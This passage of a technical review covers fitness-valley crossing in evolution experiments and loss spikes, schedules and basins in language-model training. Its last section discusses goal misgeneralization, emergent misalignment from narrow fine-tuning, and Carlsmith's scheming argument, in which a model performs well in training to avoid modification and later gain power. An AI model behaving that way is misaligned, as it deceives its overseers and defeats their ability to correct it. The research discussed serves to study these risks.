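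When Covert replayed this case without further harmful mutations, all 20 populations that started from the mutant evolved EQU, and none of the 20 that started from its parent did. He then started another 20 populations from the parent with harmful mutations allowed. Thirteen evolved EQU, all with the help of a harmful mutation. Nine took the original route, which needs two mutations and lowers fitness by 9 per cent on the way. Three took a route that lowers fitness by only 5 per cent but needs three mutations, and one took an even longer route. Thirteen crossings are too few to establish a rule, but populations crossed the shorter, deeper valley most often, which agrees with the theory of tunneling, in which an extra mutation usually delays a crossing more than extra depth does.

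Covert and colleagues cite an earlier Avida experiment in which 23 lineages evolved the EQU function. In five of them, a harmful mutation came just before EQU, and in three of those five, EQU depended on that mutation.

These crossing rates can't be applied to living organisms. Each instruction in an Avida program had a 1 in 200 chance of changing at every birth, so a full population produced about 50 mutations at any given position per generation. Covert and colleagues found that substantially raising or lowering the mutation rate reduced or eliminated the benefit of harmful mutations, but sexual recombination did not.

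### A valley between two yeast mutations

Kvitek and Sherlock (2011), in *Reciprocal Sign Epistasis between Frequently Experimentally Evolved Adaptive Mutations*, studied yeast that had reproduced asexually for 448 generations on scarce glucose. Two kinds of beneficial mutation arose repeatedly. One cut short the gene *MTH1*, and the other made extra copies of the sugar-transporter genes *HXT6* and *HXT7*. Both increase the production of sugar transporters. Yet none of the five adapted strains sequenced had both mutations, and neither did any of 22 other cells from the middle of the experiment or 24 from the end.

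Kvitek and Sherlock then built yeast with both mutations and grew it in competition with other strains. It was less fit than yeast with either mutation alone and less fit than the ancestor. Each single mutant is therefore on its own fitness peak if we consider only these two genes. To get from one peak to the other, a lineage must either lose its first mutation before gaining the second or have both for a time, and it loses fitness either way.

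The experiment shows that a valley exists, but not that any lineage crossed it. In one part of the population, *MTH1* mutants became more common before cells with extra transporter genes outcompeted them. None of the 22 cells sampled from this part had both mutations, so the cells with extra transporter genes had evidently descended from cells with a normal *MTH1*. The population moved toward another peak because a different lineage climbed it from the ancestral genotype.

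Kvitek and Sherlock describe local peaks as likely dead ends for natural selection. Their experiment could not test this over long periods, since 448 generations is much shorter than most of the waiting times in valley-crossing theory. The experiment also leaves open whether some third mutation would make the combination harmless. None of the other pairs of beneficial mutations they tested formed a valley with two peaks.

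### Estimates for mitochondrial genes

Sequence comparisons can reveal ancient crossings. Transfer RNA, a molecule that cells use to build proteins, keeps its shape partly through matched pairs of bases. A change to one base breaks the pair, and a suitable change to the other restores it. If related species have different but correctly matched pairs at the same position, a lineage probably passed through a mismatch.

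Meer and colleagues applied a model of such paired changes to mammalian mitochondria. *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?* (Nelson and Grishin, 2019) reports that Meer's team inferred crossings of valleys as deep as 2Ns = 50, where N is the effective population size and s is the disadvantage of the intermediate. With an N of 2,500, the figure used for human mitochondria, s would be 1 per cent. Sequential fixation would account for valleys at most a tenth as deep, so the estimate suggests tunneling.

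Meer and colleagues obtained nearly the same valley depth from the frequency of broken pairs. Mutation creates broken pairs at a rate μ and selection removes them at a rate s, so their expected frequency is μ/s. For example, if μ is 2 × 10⁻⁵ per generation and 0.2 per cent of pairs are broken, s is 1 per cent. Both calculations consider only the two paired bases. In real transfer RNA, mutations elsewhere in the molecule seem to compensate for a broken pair more often than a change to the mutated base's partner does.

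Nelson and Grishin wanted to estimate valley crossing for a whole protein gene, with many possible routes at once. They simulated miniature proteins of up to 16 amino acids that fold on a grid, rather than inferring the estimate from real sequences. A protein's fitness depended on its probability of folding into the correct shape. The simulation recorded the ancestry of every gene copy, so they could pick a copy at random and find the deepest valley its ancestors had crossed during a given period.

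Most of these simulations used only 200 individuals. That was enough because populations of different sizes gave similar results when Nelson and Grishin kept Nμ the same and measured depth as 2Ns. With a mutation rate matched to human mitochondria, a period corresponding to about six million years gave these results:

| Valley deeper than (2Ns) | Disadvantage if N = 2,500 | Gene copies whose ancestors crossed one |
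|---|---|---|
| 9.1 | 0.18 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 17.8 | 0.36 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 27.8 | 0.56 per cent | 3 per cent |

For a gene twice as long, with twice as many mutations, they extrapolated that the last figure would rise to about 10 per cent. From this they concluded that small protein genes cross valleys of roughly 2Ns = 30 with a probability of at least 0.1 on the time scale of human evolution.

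Many of these crossings may not have led to a new state. In the deepest valleys, the second mutation largely restored the original state by putting a similar amino acid back at the same site. The simulated populations had also already adapted, so the figures show how often they recovered from low fitness, not how often they reached a higher peak. The simulated mutations had a spread of fitness effects similar to that inferred for real mitochondrial proteins, which lends the model some support. But longer proteins and proteins that must bind to others could behave differently.

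### Tunneling and slow fitness gains

Valley crossing might also be detectable in the pace of adaptation. Guo, Vucelja and Amir (2019) studied a model with many genes, in which a small share of gene pairs interacted in their effects on fitness. According to the review *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (2026), their populations moved from peak to peak by stochastic tunneling, and the intervals between moves grew longer. As a result, fitness rose with the logarithm of time, much as a disordered magnet called a spin glass slowly loses energy.

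Suppose each valley crossing raises fitness by 1 per cent and each wait is twice as long as the one before. If the first crossing takes 1,000 generations, fitness has risen by 1 per cent at generation 1,000, about 2 per cent at generation 3,000, about 3 per cent at generation 7,000 and about 4 per cent at generation 15,000. Each further gain roughly doubles the total time, so fitness keeps rising, but eventually very slowly. Waits lengthen if the easiest crossings tend to happen first.

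In the model, tunneling can produce such a curve, but a similar curve in a real population would not prove that tunneling caused it. Kvitek and Sherlock note that bacteria in long-term experiments adapted quickly at first and then slowly, and they discuss diminishing returns as an explanation. A beneficial mutation may add less to an organism that is already well adapted, so fitness can level off even if every mutation along the way is beneficial. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to find the harmful intermediates.

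### A landscape with 514 peaks

Measuring a fitness landscape can show whether populations would need to cross valleys at all. *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) describes the *Escherichia coli* experiment mentioned at the start, which studied dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. The researchers varied nine neighboring positions in its gene, which encode three amino acids at the enzyme's active site. With four possible bases at each position, there are 4⁹, or 262,144, combinations. The researchers edited nearly all of these into bacteria and measured how well each variant grew with the drug present.

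The review *How far can you go?* reports that 17,774 variants, or 6.8 per cent, were viable. The landscape had 514 peaks, meaning variants that no single change could improve. Papkou and colleagues classed 74 of these as high. They then simulated populations that started from random viable variants and accepted only beneficial mutations. These populations ended on a high peak 76.5 per cent of the time, although only 14 per cent of peaks were high. Higher peaks tended to have larger basins, so more starting points led to them.

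The highest peak was still hard to reach, and almost a quarter of the walks ended on a low peak. A population on a low peak could improve further only by crossing a valley, acquiring several mutations at once, or mutating outside the nine positions. The researchers observed no crossings, because they measured variants and did not follow a population from one peak to another.

Routes around a valley are common partly because each variant has 27 neighbors, three at each of the nine positions. Suppose mutation A lowers fitness from 1 to 0.99, while A and B together raise it to 1.05. A third mutation, C, might raise fitness to 1.01 by itself, to 1.02 with A, and to 1.04 with both A and B. A population can then reach 1.05 by gaining C, A and B in that order and then losing C. This takes four steps instead of two, but each step raises fitness. Li and colleagues call these routes multidimensional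 bypasses.

### Crossing a valley or going round it

A route around a fitness valley can include steps that don't increase fitness. Li and colleagues describe work on reconstructed ancestors of the receptor for the hormone cortisol. One mutation that made the receptor highly specific would have been harmful if another, permissive mutation had not occurred first. The reconstruction is evidence that the receptor evolved by a route around a valley.

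The digital organisms allow a direct comparison between valley crossing and a neutral route. In one of the 36 cases, two mutations together enabled EQU. The first mutation lowered fitness by about 4 per cent in one order and was neutral in the other. Covert replayed this case 50 times with both routes open. EQU evolved 49 times, 26 times through a harmful mutation and 23 times without one. A neutral route of the same length therefore did not stop populations from crossing the valley, at least at Avida's high mutation rate.

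Covert also blocked neutral mutations, counting as neutral any that changed fitness by less than 1 per cent. The number of harmful mutations that became useful and lasted to the end rose from 36 to 247. But when he replayed these 247 cases with neutral mutations allowed again, starting from the harmful mutant gave significantly higher fitness in only 23 and significantly lower fitness in eight. Crossing most of these valleys therefore gave no clear advantage once neutral mutations were available. When he blocked both neutral and harmful mutations, the populations barely adapted.

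A population may also end up on a lower peak that is easier to reach. Rodrigues and Shakhnovich (2019), in *Adaptation to mutational inactivation of an essential gene*, disabled the same *E. coli* enzyme by changing one amino acid and let the bacteria adapt on a nutrient supplement. In three of the evolving lines, a further mutation at that site partly reversed the damage. The other lines instead lost the function of two other genes, which let them grow on very little supplement without restoring the enzyme, though they never became fully independent of the supplement.

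Biologists who work with measured landscapes now tend to regard them as rugged but navigable. Li and colleagues report this pattern in enzymes, fluorescent proteins, viral proteins and the stretches of DNA that control genes. They suggest that the many peaks may do more to make evolution less predictable than to trap populations, because chance determines which peak a population climbs. They add that a region can be easy to navigate under one set of conditions and highly constrained under another. The gene networks that control embryonic development may be much more constrained than single genes, though there is little evidence so far.

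There is no comparable count of crossings and bypasses for a natural population. In the control runs of the digital experiment, only 11 of 22,263 mutations, about one in 2,000, were harmful steps with a clear lasting benefit, even though mutation was unusually frequent. Populations therefore probably reach higher fitness mainly by going around valleys, with crossings most likely where mutations are frequent or neutral routes are scarce. Nelson and Grishin expect more crossings in fast-mutating viruses, although frequent recombination may interfere with them in viruses such as HIV.

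## Records of large training runs: loss spikes and schedules

The loss jumps suddenly during the training of many large language models, sometimes hundreds of times in one run. Developers have found several causes for these spikes, some of them unrelated to barriers between basins. The loss usually recovers within a few steps, and the published records do not establish that any spike moved a model into a different basin. The fast fall in loss near the end of training, when developers lower the learning rate, looks like a descent within one valley.

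### How often the loss spikes

PaLM, which Google described in 2022, was a language model with 540 billion weights. *COPUS* (2026) recounts that Chowdhery and colleagues saw roughly 20 loss spikes while training it. After a spike, they went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch of data that had triggered the spike. The developers of OPT, another model from 2022, lowered the learning rate before restarting.

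*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives much more detailed figures for six models. The team counted a spike whenever the loss rose above its recent median by more than five times its usual fluctuation. They included spikes on branches of training that they discarded when they returned to a checkpoint. A rollback in the table is a return of more than 250 steps.

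| Weights | Steps | Spikes in the final run | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 0.6 million | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 million | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 1.1 million | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 1.1 million | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 1.1 million | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion | 0.45 million | 154 | 222 | 40 |

Most spikes were brief. Half of those in the first phase of the largest model's final run lasted four steps or fewer. The 7-billion-parameter and 32-billion-parameter models trained on the same batches in the same order, yet the 7-billion model had four times as many spikes in its final run, so the data alone can't explain the difference.

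The learning rate seems to affect when spikes occur. The smallest model's learning rate fell throughout training, and 91 per cent of its spikes came in the first 40 per cent of the run. The other models kept their highest rate to the end, and 43 to 67 per cent of their spikes came that early. *K2-V2* (2025) also describes spikes concentrated near the start of training in an earlier model with a falling rate. This fits the theory, since training remains stable at greater sharpness when the learning rate is lower, but the models also differed in other ways.

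Some large models train with almost no loss spikes. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports none in a run of 15.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports one. A large model can therefore reach a low loss without spikes.

### What sets off a spike

Unusual data can trigger a spike. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on the fully open language model OLMo 2, says that the batches where spikes occurred often contained a short sequence repeated many times. The same sequence could cause a spike in a larger model but not in a smaller one, or stop causing it after the developers reshuffled the data. Leaving such sequences out of the loss removed many, but not all, of the jumps in gradient size.

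An episode in the largest K2-Horizon model also suggests that data are only part of the cause. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The team restarted repeatedly from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. When the team went back to step 196,000, training passed that point without a spike, though new spikes appeared a few hundred steps later. If the replays used the same batches, the spike depended on the weights or the optimizer's memory as well as the data. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that in much smaller models, skipping the triggering batches only postponed the spikes.

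The optimizer's memory matters because Adam divides the step for each weight by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. When gradients have been small for a long time, v is small, and the same gradient produces a larger step. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, tested this on the loss θ²/2, which has a curvature of 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent is stable there at any learning rate below 2. With Adam at far lower rates, the loss first fell and then rose sharply, each time when the learning rate divided by √v reached about 38.

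That figure follows from the stability threshold. Adam's momentum setting of 0.9 raises the usual limit of 2 to 2 × 1.9/0.1, or 38. When the gradients start to grow, v should grow too and shorten the steps, but with common settings it averages over about 1,000 steps and reacts too slowly. The bowl has only one basin, so these spikes can't be barrier crossings. *COPUS* describes the same lag in language models. When the batch size and learning rate increased together, v still reflected the old gradients, so the steps were too large until it adjusted.

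Another proposed cause of loss spikes is attention scores that grow too large. These scores determine how much a transformer draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one. In a test model with 53 billion weights, Kimi K2's developers saw them exceed 1,000, a level that usually leads to instability. For the full model, they capped the scores at 100 by shrinking the weights that produce them. If the largest score is 400, halving both weight matrices reduces it to 100. The largest scores stayed at the cap until about 30 per cent of the way through training, then fell below it. The full run had no spikes, but there was no uncapped run of the same size for comparison.

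Chen and colleagues ran a controlled test on the scores a model gives to each possible next token. Adding the same constant to all of these scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a shared drift is harmless in exact arithmetic. But in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, numbers near 1,000 are 4 apart, so scores of 1,000 and 1,001 round to the same value, although the second token should be 2.7 times as likely. In a model with 28 million weights, lower precision made training fail sooner, while 32-bit arithmetic prevented the failure even though the scores still grew. In this case the loss rose because of rounding errors, without any barrier in the loss surface.

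The best large-scale evidence on the stability threshold comes from Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* Starting from checkpoints of language models with up to 787 million weights, they simulated further training on a simplified loss surface that kept only the slope and curvature at the checkpoint. After they compensated for downward curvature, the simulation in their main illustration was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged at 1.2 times that rate. Most of the training they examined was this close to the threshold, except when the learning rate or the batch size was small.

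Being near the edge of stability is thus normal and doesn't explain why a spike happens at one step and not another. Cai and colleagues also found that the loss always curved downward in some directions, which contradicts the assumption in Kramers' formula that the weights rest at the bottom of a basin. Farid lists as an open problem whether the spikes in large runs are catapults, crossings of the stability threshold or escapes from a basin.

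It is hard to infer what caused a problem in a full-scale run from the remedy used, because developers rarely repeat such a run without the remedy. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that loss spikes recurred after rollbacks. The developers then changed how the model assigns tokens to its specialized subnetworks, called experts, and limited extreme values inside the network. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes another model of this type, whose developers had little time and made six changes at once when the work was no longer evenly spread across experts. If such a run then goes smoothly, nobody can tell which change was responsible.

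### Checkpoints before and after a spike

The weights may be in a different basin even after the loss returns to its old level. In the two-weight example, one run spiked but stayed in its valley, and another changed valleys without a spike.

*BioMatrix* (2026), a paper on two biology models with 1.7 and 4 billion weights, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike. The loss on unseen data was about the same, and training continued smoothly without intervention. The spikes therefore did no substantial lasting damage to average performance, but the models may still have crossed into different basins, since two basins can have the same loss.

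Longer spikes can do more harm. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and hardly affect performance, from wide ones, which sometimes reduce test results almost to the level of guessing. The K2-V2 developers rolled back training only for wide spikes, because these sometimes hurt performance on later tasks.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes the clearest lasting change, in a family of chemistry models whose loss jumped and did not recover with further training. The largest eigenvalues of the weight matrices in one type of layer varied before the jump and were nearly uniform right after it, while those in the attention layers varied about as much as before. The weights had clearly moved to a worse region, but it is unknown whether a barrier separated that region from the old one, since a network can also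 get stuck on a plateau.

Bai and colleagues sort spikes into four types by the training and test loss before and after each spike, and suggest that some may be moves between basins. Testing this would require measuring the loss along paths between checkpoints from before and after a spike. The K2 Team has published 68 checkpoints of its largest model, but even if all of them came from the 450,000 steps of its main training, they would be more than 6,000 steps apart on average. A barrier between two of them could come from the ordinary training in between, so pairs with the same spacing but no spike would be needed as controls.

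Rollbacks also remove the most informative cases. In one discarded branch of that model, the loss rose from 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. It was still elevated when the branch ended, so we cannot know where the weights would have settled.

A model can also change while its loss curve stays smooth. During a later stage of training, the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model's scores fell by about 28 percentage points on a test of general knowledge and reasoning and 15 on school mathematics, without a spike in the loss. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested.

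### The river valley

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes models trained with 2,000 steps of warmup, a constant learning rate for most of the run, and a final decay over 50,000 or 100,000 steps. Warmup helps prevent early spikes. When OLMo 2's developers wanted a test run that spiked quickly, they mainly shortened the warmup. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and much faster once the learning rate starts to decay.

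*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen et al., 2024) explains this drop by comparing the loss surface to a river valley. The walls are steep, and the river at the bottom slopes gently down. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the walls while they move downstream. Lowering the rate lets them settle close to the river, and the loss falls to reflect progress that the bouncing had hidden.

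The size of this effect follows from the earlier formula for noise in a basin, in which the variance of a weight is the temperature D divided by the curvature h. Bouncing adds ½h × D/h, or D/2, to the loss in each steep direction, regardless of how steep it is. With a temperature of 0.01 and 100 steep directions, the total is 0.5. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduces this to 0.05, so the loss falls by 0.45 even if the weights do not move downstream. *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) likewise derives an extra loss proportional to the learning rate.

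OLMo 2's developers tested part of the river-valley account. They trained a model at four learning rates, the highest four times the lowest, and after 300 billion tokens reduced each rate to zero. The runs with higher rates had higher losses at the end of the constant phase, but after the decay all four had nearly the same loss. The extra loss was therefore temporary, as the account predicts. The account also predicts that a higher rate carries the weights further downstream, which should give a lower loss after the decay. There was little sign of this, although the run with the lowest rate finished with a slightly higher loss than the others.

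If the drop comes from weaker noise, a larger batch should have the same effect as a lower learning rate. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) compares dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, and dividing the learning rate by four while multiplying the batch size by four, all at the same point in training. These changes reduce the noise equally, and training followed almost the same course after each. Dividing the learning rate by only four gave a noticeably different result. A larger batch does not raise the stability threshold of 2/η, so access to sharper regions is probably not the main reason for the drop.

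### One valley or several

A fast drop could also mean that the weights have entered a new valley. Averaging checkpoints helps to distinguish these explanations. The average of two points on opposite walls of one valley lies near the river, where the loss is lower, while averaging points from different valleys usually gives a higher loss. In the two-weight example, the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) average to (0, 0), where the loss is 0.5.

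The K2 Team held the learning rate constant for five of its models and averaged the last checkpoints instead of lowering the rate. *WSM* (2025) also proposes merging checkpoints instead of decaying the learning rate. If the bouncing is independent across ten checkpoints, averaging them reduces the extra loss to a tenth, as much as a tenfold cut in the learning rate would. When averaging works, it suggests that the checkpoints lie in one valley and that training can reach its floor without crossing a barrier.

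*Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) also reports that, when the learning rate falls steadily, the loss of language models closely follows the theory for convex functions. A convex function has only one basin, so the theory predicts the drop in loss without any barrier crossing, though a surface with many basins might produce a similar curve.

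*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) examined a schedule that repeatedly raises the learning rate. It found that the schedule tended to move the weights over barriers on the straight line between two points in training. But the experiments did not support the claim that such a schedule makes a network settle in a series of local minima and escape from each.

Lowering the learning rate might also lead runs into different branches of a valley that forks further down. OLMo 2's developers trained several copies of the same model while lowering the learning rate to zero, giving each copy the same mix of data in a different order. This is close to the splitting experiments on small networks, but with models of 7 to 32 billion weights. Averaging the copies' weights consistently produced a model that scored better than the individual copies, which would be surprising if high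 barriers had separated them. The scores came from standard tests, which don't measure every difference in behavior.

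## Evidence and arguments about learned strategies and goals

Two networks can score almost equally on a standard test while using different methods to get their answers. The random seed alone can decide which method a network learns, and there is often a loss barrier on the straight line between networks that use different methods. In the experiments below, a network's method depended mostly on its early training and its data. A large learning rate led to one switch between methods, and no experiment traced a switch to minibatch noise. This evidence bears on a dispute about whether training in small steps could give an AI model an unintended goal when each part of that goal makes the model do worse until the other parts are in place.

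### Language models that ignore word order

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) compared 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned, or trained further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

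A model can do well at judging whether one sentence follows from another by checking whether they share words. That shortcut fails on a pair such as "The judge praised the lawyer" and "The lawyer praised the judge", which use the same words but don't imply each other. Juneja and colleagues calculated the loss along the straight line between each pair of models and grouped models with low barriers between them. They found two clusters, the smaller with 12 models.

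| Average accuracy | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence pairs | 84.4 per cent | 83.9 per cent |
| Pairs with shared words where the second sentence doesn't follow | 30.1 per cent | 9.6 per cent |

The models in the smaller cluster seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger cluster used grammar but often applied a faulty rule, accepting any second sentence that appeared as a complete phrase within the first. The clusters differed much more in method than in ordinary accuracy. Sharpness poorly predicted which method a model used, so a preference for flat minima would not reliably have selected the better method.

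Juneja and colleagues also tracked models during fine-tuning on another task, judging whether two questions have the same meaning. Some models near the edge of the weaker cluster moved toward the better one, while those near its center settled further into it. The experiment did not vary the batch size or the learning rate, so it cannot show whether noise moved the models at the edge or they were still moving downhill in loss.

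Curved paths of nearly constant loss also connect models from different clusters, so the true barrier may be close to zero. The entropic confinement that Di Carlo and colleagues describe could still keep training from following such a path.

Not all language models form these clusters. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pre-trained for longer, showed no clear clusters and did better on the misleading pairs. The clusters also largely disappeared in BERT when Juneja and colleagues trained the final layer alone before training the rest. That first stage has only one basin, so all the runs began the second stage from similar weights. This suggests that the final layer's random starting weights helped separate the runs early, much as a single changed weight did in Kwok and colleagues' image networks.

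### A shortcut that survives fine-tuning

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) added a deliberate shortcut to CIFAR-10 photographs, a small box whose position indicated the class. Networks trained on these images learned to use the box, while networks trained on ordinary images had to use the picture itself. There was a barrier on the straight line between the two kinds of network, even after they reordered the hidden units to match. A simple curved path had no barrier, and they prove that some barrier-free path always exists if the network is large enough.

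They then trained networks on data in which 60 per cent of the images had a box, and tried to remove the shortcut by fine-tuning the networks on 2,500 images without one. The table gives the accuracy after fine-tuning. In the last column, the picture shows a different class from the one the box indicates, and a high score means that the network still follows the box.

| Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Randomly placed box | Correct box, wrong picture |
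|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Method of Lubana and colleagues | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |

At the two ordinary learning rates, the networks classified clean images fairly well but still followed the box whenever there was one. A larger learning rate made networks ignore the box, but with only 2,500 clean images it often left them poor at recognizing the pictures, because it destroyed much of what they had learned.

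The large learning rate therefore caused a switch, but the switch may not have been a barrier crossing. Lubana and colleagues found a barrier on the straight line between the old and new networks when they measured loss on images with boxes. The fine-tuning used images without boxes, which have a different loss surface, and the run may have gone downhill on that surface. The experiment also did not separate the effect of longer steps from the effect of stronger minibatch noise.

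The shortcut could have survived at lower rates for a simpler reason than a barrier. The clean images contained no boxes, so the network's response to a box had no effect on the loss, and training did not directly push it to change. The successful method brought images with boxes back into training. It added one term to the loss that favored similar internal responses to images with and without boxes, and another that favored a barrier on the straight line to the old network. It therefore changed the network's strategy by changing the loss surface rather than relying on a chance escape.

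Even a small learning rate changed the networks' method in one case, when the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training. These networks had learned nothing useful about the pictures, so they had to learn a new method to lower the loss on clean images.

### Goals that training never tells apart

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues described a similar ambiguity in an agent that learned a video game from rewards. The agent had to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end. It could still avoid obstacles, but it had learned to reach the end instead of the coin. Reaching the end and reaching the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so neither noise nor a large step was needed to switch the agent from one goal to the other.

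A formula for the gradient shows why training could not tell the two apart. The gradient of the average loss is

sum over situations of (frequency of the situation) × (gradient in that situation).

If levels with the coin in the middle never appear in training, the agent's behavior in them adds nothing to the sum, however bad it would be. If one in a million examples is such a level and each batch has 1,000 examples, one appears about once every 1,000 steps, and even then it has little influence.

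Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives a similar example, in which all the gold things a model encounters in training happen to be coins. A model with the goal of getting gold things in general then does as well in training as one with the goal of getting coins. Developers can remedy this by adding training situations in which the two goals lead to different behavior, but only for differences they think of or discover.

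Training can change a behavior that never occurs during training, because the same weights also affect behaviors that do occur. This makes it hard to predict how a model will behave in new situations, as work on fine-tuned chatbots shows.

### Broad misalignment from narrow data

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a chatbot to write insecure computer code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The model could in principle have learned to write insecure code and otherwise behaved as before. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues studied why training doesn't find this narrower solution and concluded that the broad one is more efficient and more stable.

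If a barrier kept training away from a narrow solution with equally low loss, a different learning-rate schedule might get past it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the learning rate smoothly, and others repeatedly raised it again. They looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better answers to unrelated questions than the other. The largest gap in answer quality between such runs shrank as they collected more answers, which suggests that it was mostly chance.

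None of the schedules produced a switch to a narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs may all have ended in the same minimum or in different minima with the same broad effect. They tested one model on one dataset, so other schedules or data might still lead to a narrow solution.

Their other results suggest that training can reach the broad solution by going downhill. In most cases, misalignment increased steadily as the training loss fell. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal responses to the training questions and to unrelated questions in similar directions. If one change to the weights affects both, a purely narrow solution needs a further change to cancel the effect on unrelated questions, and the financial data don't train the model to cancel it.

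Some of the harm may come from the loss of earlier safety training. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website, even the most popular answers caused some broad misalignment, although the least popular ones caused more. The popular answers seem unlikely to have taught the models a harmful goal.

The effect is also easy to reverse, though the evidence for this depends on details of the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first seemed to show that a few good examples could quickly undo the misalignment, but much of this reversal depended on the length of the answers. When the answers were of comparable length, fine-tuning could make the models misaligned and aligned again in repeated cycles. Changes in the data drove these switches by giving the model a new loss surface each time, so a state at the bottom of a basin on the old data may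 be on a slope on the new data.

### Carlsmith's objection from small steps

Carlsmith asks whether training could produce a model that performs well only because it plans to gain power later, which he calls scheming. Scheming involves a goal that the model itself pursues, but it also requires weight settings that training may or may not reach by small steps.

One of his examples is a model that has learned in training to satisfy its curiosity within a single task, and loses some reward by doing so. If it wanted to satisfy its curiosity over the long term and understood that it was in training, it might perform perfectly for now to avoid being changed. This would raise its reward, which corresponds to a lower loss. The gradient, however, reflects only the effects of tiny changes. A model whose curiosity extends slightly further into the future may still have no reason to behave differently,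 especially if it cannot expect to escape later modification. The benefit appears only after a larger change, and until then the gradient doesn't push the model toward long-term curiosity.

Changing a model's goal is harder if no separate part of the model stores it. The goal may instead depend on many habits and patterns of attention that also help with the current task. Changing it would then require altering many of these and adding new machinery for planning ahead. Carlsmith compares this to slightly adjusting the connections in a man's brain to turn him from someone who mainly wants to spend time with his family into someone devoted to the distant future.

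He considers this a fairly strong objection to the idea that training would turn a model into a schemer because scheming pays. But he does not consider it decisive, because people have poor intuitions about what small improvements can achieve in a space with very many dimensions. It once seemed implausible to many that eyes could evolve in this way. Several mechanisms might therefore provide a route:

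- Part of the model may develop a long-term goal for some other reason. Once that part helps performance, training can strengthen it gradually.
- Many different long-term goals could motivate scheming, so one of them may be close to whatever goal the model already has.
- With many weights, there may be a path around what looks like a barrier when only a few of them change.

The number of possible goals does not by itself make scheming likely. Early training brings a model close to the goal its developers reward, and Carlsmith argues that a small correction toward that goal may be easier than rebuilding the model around long-term plans. He put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a model that is somewhat more capable than humans, pursues goals and understands its training. This figure is his personal judgement based on many considerations and does not estimate how often training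 crosses barriers.

The argument from high dimension is strongest when any of a large class of endpoints is acceptable, because having an improving path from most points doesn't mean that the path leads to one particular goal. In the enzyme landscape that Papkou and colleagues measured, most simulated populations reached a high peak, but the highest peak was hard to reach.

### Changing two parts at once

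Leo Gao's *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* (2021) gives an example in which a genetic algorithm seems to get stuck and gradient descent does not. A network contains two identical modules and gives a useless answer whenever their outputs differ. A random mutation changes one module and ruins the answer, so selection removes it. Gradient descent can change both modules in the same way.

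A small calculation shows how this works. Let each module have one weight, x and y, and let the loss be

½((x + y)/2 − 1)² + 50(x − y)².

At x = y = 0 the loss is 0.5. Raising x alone to 0.1 increases it to 0.95, but raising both to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.41. The slope at the starting point is the same for both weights, so a gradient step raises them equally.

One objection concerns speed, because requiring the modules to match slows training a great deal, though it does not stop it. When the two weights differ slightly, the loss has a curvature of 200 in the direction that separates them. By the 2/η rule, the learning rate must be below 0.01, or rounding errors will grow into large oscillations. At that rate, each step removes only half a per cent of the remaining distance to the minimum.

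The apparent valley in Gao's example also depends on large single changes. If x alone rises by less than about 0.01, the loss falls, so selection would accept the change. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, shows that a simple genetic algorithm with small enough mutations behaves like noisy gradient descent with a limit on the step length.

Some people draw a broader conclusion: gradient descent can assemble a mechanism with many parts before any of them is useful, because it changes all the weights at once. This does not follow. For very small changes a and b to two weights, the change in a smooth loss is approximately

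a × (slope for the first weight) + b × (slope for the second).

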